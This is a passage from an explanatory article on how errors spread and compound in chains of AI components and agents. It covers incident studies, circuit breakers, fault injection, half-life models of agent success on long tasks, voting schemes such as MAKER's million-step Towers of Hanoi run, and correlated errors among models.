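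Of the reports, 97 came from 12 open-source projects and 53 from a few companies. To qualify, an incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or alert the staff on call. These rules exclude errors that a later component absorbed, so the study can't show how often errors are harmless. They also exclude failures that nobody noticed or explained, which probably makes silent failures look rarer than they are.

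Paul and Nandy don't say how they chose among the qualifying reports, so the shares in the table are best read as describing these 150 incidents, not as failure rates for pipelines in general. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more systematic selection, a sample of 385 from 13,602 documented faults, chosen to represent different types of project.

At least one incident is also doubtful as printed. A conversion between two programming languages supposedly changed 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which then failed a test for exact equality. Both languages normally store these as the same number.

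### Circuit breakers and output checks

Paul and Nandy tested remedies with fault injection, deliberately putting faults into a system. They built a question-answering pipeline with six components and designed one fault for each of the 23 kinds of failure. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each remedy.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a component that keeps failing, in this case after five failures within 30 seconds. For the next 30 seconds, later components receive a prepared fallback message instead of waiting. The circuit breaker reduced the average number of components that a fault reached by 89%, from 3.8 to 0.4. This measures how far faults spread, not how many users got what they asked for. If the translator in a dubbing pipeline stops working, a circuit breaker can keep the rest of the system running, but the user still has no French audio.

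A circuit breaker also has to detect the failures first. A component that returns a fluent but wrong answer reports no technical error, so the breaker needs some measure of quality.

Output checks provide such a measure. One check required the retrieved documents to have an average similarity to the query of at least 0.62. In the nine-day incident, the average had fallen from 0.78 to 0.41, so a check like this could have caught it on the first day. Another check compared the final answer with the documents. Together, the checks caught 73% of silent degradation and added a median of 0.12 seconds per request. Paul and Nandy don't report how often the checks rejected good outputs, so the net benefit is unclear.

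Systems with at least three remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the comparison is weak because many teams already retry failed calls automatically.

### How realistic are injected faults?

The experiment gave each kind of failure equal weight, although some are much more common than others. Outdated indexes caused 10.7% of the incidents but account for only one of the 23 injected faults. The 89% and 73% therefore don't predict what share of real incidents the remedies would prevent, even in a pipeline identical to the one tested.

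Some real faults are also hard to imitate. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared nine kinds of failure in AI services with the fault-injection tools then available. None of the tools it listed covered defective code or configuration errors. Paul and Nandy's experiment fills part of this gap with a fault that silently replaces the model behind the search index. Language models can now write faults to suit a particular program, but *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) cautions that these faults aren't necessarily representative of real ones.

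The position of a fault matters too. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) used 184 real failed runs in which people had marked the decisive error. These errors tended to come early, whereas researchers can inject an error at any step. An early error can affect more of the later steps, but there are also more steps that could correct it. Larger collections now exist, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) mentions one with 12,000 failed runs.

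Even a realistic fault can mislead researchers if they don't check what information the system had. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an airline tool that reported a successful booking change but left the booking as it was. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs it never looked at the unchanged booking, and in 27 it looked only after relying on the report. The agent had the contrary evidence beforehand in only the other 17 runs, so only those could be failures to notice it.

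In a related test, the agent relied on the false report in 76 runs when it had a cue to read the booking again, and in all 115 runs when the cue was removed. The injected fault was the same both times, so the difference came from how easily the agent could discover it.

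## Long chains: how success falls with length and how voting restores it

If every step succeeds 99% of the time, then by the product rule a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance of success, and a chain of a million steps has practically none. Few pipelines of specialised models are long enough to test this, so most of the evidence comes from language models that carry out many steps of one task.

### A half-life for AI agents

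In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the rule to tasks that don't divide neatly into steps. His data covered 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and related fields, and came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it.

Suppose an agent's risk of failure is the same in every minute of that human time, at a rate λ. Divide a task of t minutes into n equal pieces, each of which fails with probability λt/n. By the product rule, the agent completes all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

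S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h),

where h = ln 2 ÷ λ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The formula gives it a 25% chance on a task of 118 minutes. For an 80% chance, the task can last at most 59 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 19 minutes, and for a 99% chance, 51 seconds. METR itself estimated 15 minutes for an 80% chance.

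Ord drew such curves over METR's charts and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one. The fit was worse for human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord compares this with a prediction of 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4% and the gap is even larger.

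There were also signs that a constant failure rate doesn't fit the AI agents' results. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the data, the task length for 80% success was 4 to 6 times shorter than for 50%, whereas a constant failure rate would make it 3.1 times shorter.

Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve,

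S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k shows whether the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6 and the same 59-minute half-life, the longest task that Claude could do 99% of the time shrinks from 51 seconds to 3. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the new one but gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer, so nobody knows how long a task can be if it has to succeed almost every time.

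The apparent fall in the failure rate may also come from averaging easy and hard tasks together. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 240 minutes. The average success rate is then 54.5% for one-hour tasks and 38.5% for two-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a constant failure rate would give 0.545² = 29.7% for two-hour tasks. The average falls more slowly because the easier tasks make up a growing share of the successes as length increases, even though the failure rate is constant within every task.

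*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs can help. In one example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 38.5% of the time, as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is expected if the failure rate is constant. If the two one-hour runs succeed together more often than the single two-hour run does, the failure rate rises during a task.

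Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the failure rate falls. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, it seemed to rise. In the newer release, the rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder per minute, the failure rate will seem to rise even if it doesn't. Distinguishing a real rise from harder tasks would require testing the same task at several lengths.

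### When the plan is already given

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task that needs no planning, so any mistake must be an execution error. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about

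H = ln s ÷ ln p.

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a chain of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress can seem to slow down on short tests while the length of chain a model can complete grows tenfold.

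In the experiment, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce that result, so accuracy must have fallen after the nearly perfect start. The models could reliably look up numbers or add pairs of them for much longer than they could do both while keeping track of the total.

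Other tasks follow the product rule more closely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs of tasks with different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant success rate per step described the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. Tests on short chains alone would not reveal this drop.

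### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues suspected that models were imitating their own mistakes. They replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model became. Very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong answers in it lowered their accuracy too.

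The growing length of the conversation better explains why the first mistake came so early, since smaller models lost accuracy even when the history was correct. Imitation of earlier mistakes can't explain it, because there are none to imitate before the first. Imitation matters more in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely. When Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failed agent runs, they judged that between 20% and 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern. This is a rough estimate, because it is often unclear which steps were wrong.

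When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even if all their earlier answers were wrong. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, but only on tasks that don't depend on older information. Telling models to check their previous answers had mixed results. Some reached their text limit sooner, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking.

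A translation model in a fixed dubbing chain is largely safe from this problem because it receives a transcript, not its earlier translations. An orchestrator such as Orchestrator-8B is more exposed because it reads the whole history before each decision. AOrchestra gives each helper only selected information, which might therefore reduce errors as well as cost.

Reasoning also made much longer chains possible. When 2025 models could reason and received all the words at once, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the product rule, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps, which would still make a million-step chain almost certain to fail.

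### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a chain of more than a million steps with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

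MAKER uses a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history, and the model returns the next move and the new position. For each move, the system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, three identical answers are enough when there are no other votes, but if one vote is wrong, the right answer needs four.

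Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins with j votes against it, that sequence of votes has probability p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j. Exchanging every right and wrong vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and which is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k. This factor doesn't depend on j, so it applies to the totals as well:

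P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − p)^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The table shows what this means for the puzzle if each vote is right 99% of the time:

| Lead needed, k | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of solving the whole puzzle | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
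| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.3 million |

Each move takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) votes on average, so raising the required lead by one vote adds about one call per move. It also makes errors 99 times rarer, so a chain can be 99 times as long with about the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

Voting on larger pieces of work would be far less efficient. A single call that had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy each would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the system would need several matching successes.

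MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. The researchers had noticed that confused replies tended to be long or badly formatted. About 10% of the very long replies were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of the shorter ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted replies also left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

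With k set to 3, the system made every move correctly. It needed at least 3.1 million replies, so price mattered in choosing the model. Some reasoning models made fewer errors, but the improvement was too small to justify their price.

A short ordinary program could also solve the puzzle, so the result matters as a test of error correction. The conditions were also favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model couldn't make a planning error. Each position had one correct move under that strategy, so a program could compare answers exactly. Translations are harder to compare, because two good ones may be worded differently and split the vote. A system can ask for a move several times before making it, but it can't repeat a step that sends an email, so it would have to vote on the text before sending it.

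### When votes share an error

An average error rate of 1% can mean that every vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, or that the model gets the same one step in 100 wrong every time. Voting removes nearly all of the first kind of error and none of the second. It even lowers accuracy on a step where most votes are wrong. If 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on a wrong answer, voting with k set to 3 finds the right answer only 23% of the time.

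The Hanoi errors were mostly of the first kind. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never failed on the same move. But the full puzzle had a few moves with unusually high error rates, and one took 18 rounds of voting. A single step like that could make a longer chain fail.

Voting did little to improve results on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, even when the system took as many samples as it could with the compute that reasoning would have used. More samples can't help much if the model usually gets a step wrong without reasoning.

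Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors by collecting 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a program works. Repeated votes from one model were almost identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 between the underlying judgements, and a majority of three votes gave almost no improvement. The correlation was about 0.6 between open models from different families.

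In their simplest model, each judgement is partly shared and partly a model's own. Adding voters cancels out the individual parts but leaves the shared part. If every model is right with probability p and their judgements have correlation ρ, even an infinitely large majority vote is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, this gives 13.9%. One model alone is wrong 20% of the time, so an unlimited number of voters removes less than a third of the errors.

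Li and Hai's results are compatible with MAKER's because they involve different kinds of error. GPT-4.1 mini could do every move in the puzzle but occasionally made a mistake. A model that has learned a common misconception will usually repeat it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found both kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. One model's answers to a question scattered independently around their average, but the average was often wrong. Different models tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme values.

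In practice, voting gains little because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models with about 82% accuracy each would have reached 91% by majority vote if their errors were independent. The actual gain was about one percentage point. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, probably partly because weaker models had an equal vote. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a reliable way to check answers could do much better than voting.

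Voting may work better with models from different companies, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after controlling for ability and task type. *Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. As component models improve, they make fewer errors, but voting may correct a smaller share of those that remain.

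### Does a coordinator stop errors from spreading?

A system can also have one model check the others' work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine language models and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. The last column of the table comes from the published success rates, and divides each team's failure rate by the single agent's:

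| Structure | Success | Published "error amplification" | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The amplification of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails more than half the time. The paper reports that they failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as often, slightly more than the average success rates imply. In the researchers' statistical model, amplification had no significant effect on performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

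The independent agents are a poor test of voting too, because a program joined their answers without comparing them or choosing the most common one. Their low score shows that extra agents don't help when nobody checks their work. The coordinator avoided that loss, but on average it did no better than a single agent.

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time, a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent completed one recipe in three actions: looking it up, placing the materials and crafting the object. The team assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, and spent much of its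 budget on messages.

The steps in a dubbing chain also depend on each other, but that doesn't mean one model should do them all. MAKER divided a strictly sequential task among more than a million calls. The calls ran in a fixed order and each passed on the complete position of the disks, so no negotiation was needed. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested, by contrast, had to agree on who would do what, and their messages could leave out something the next agent needed.
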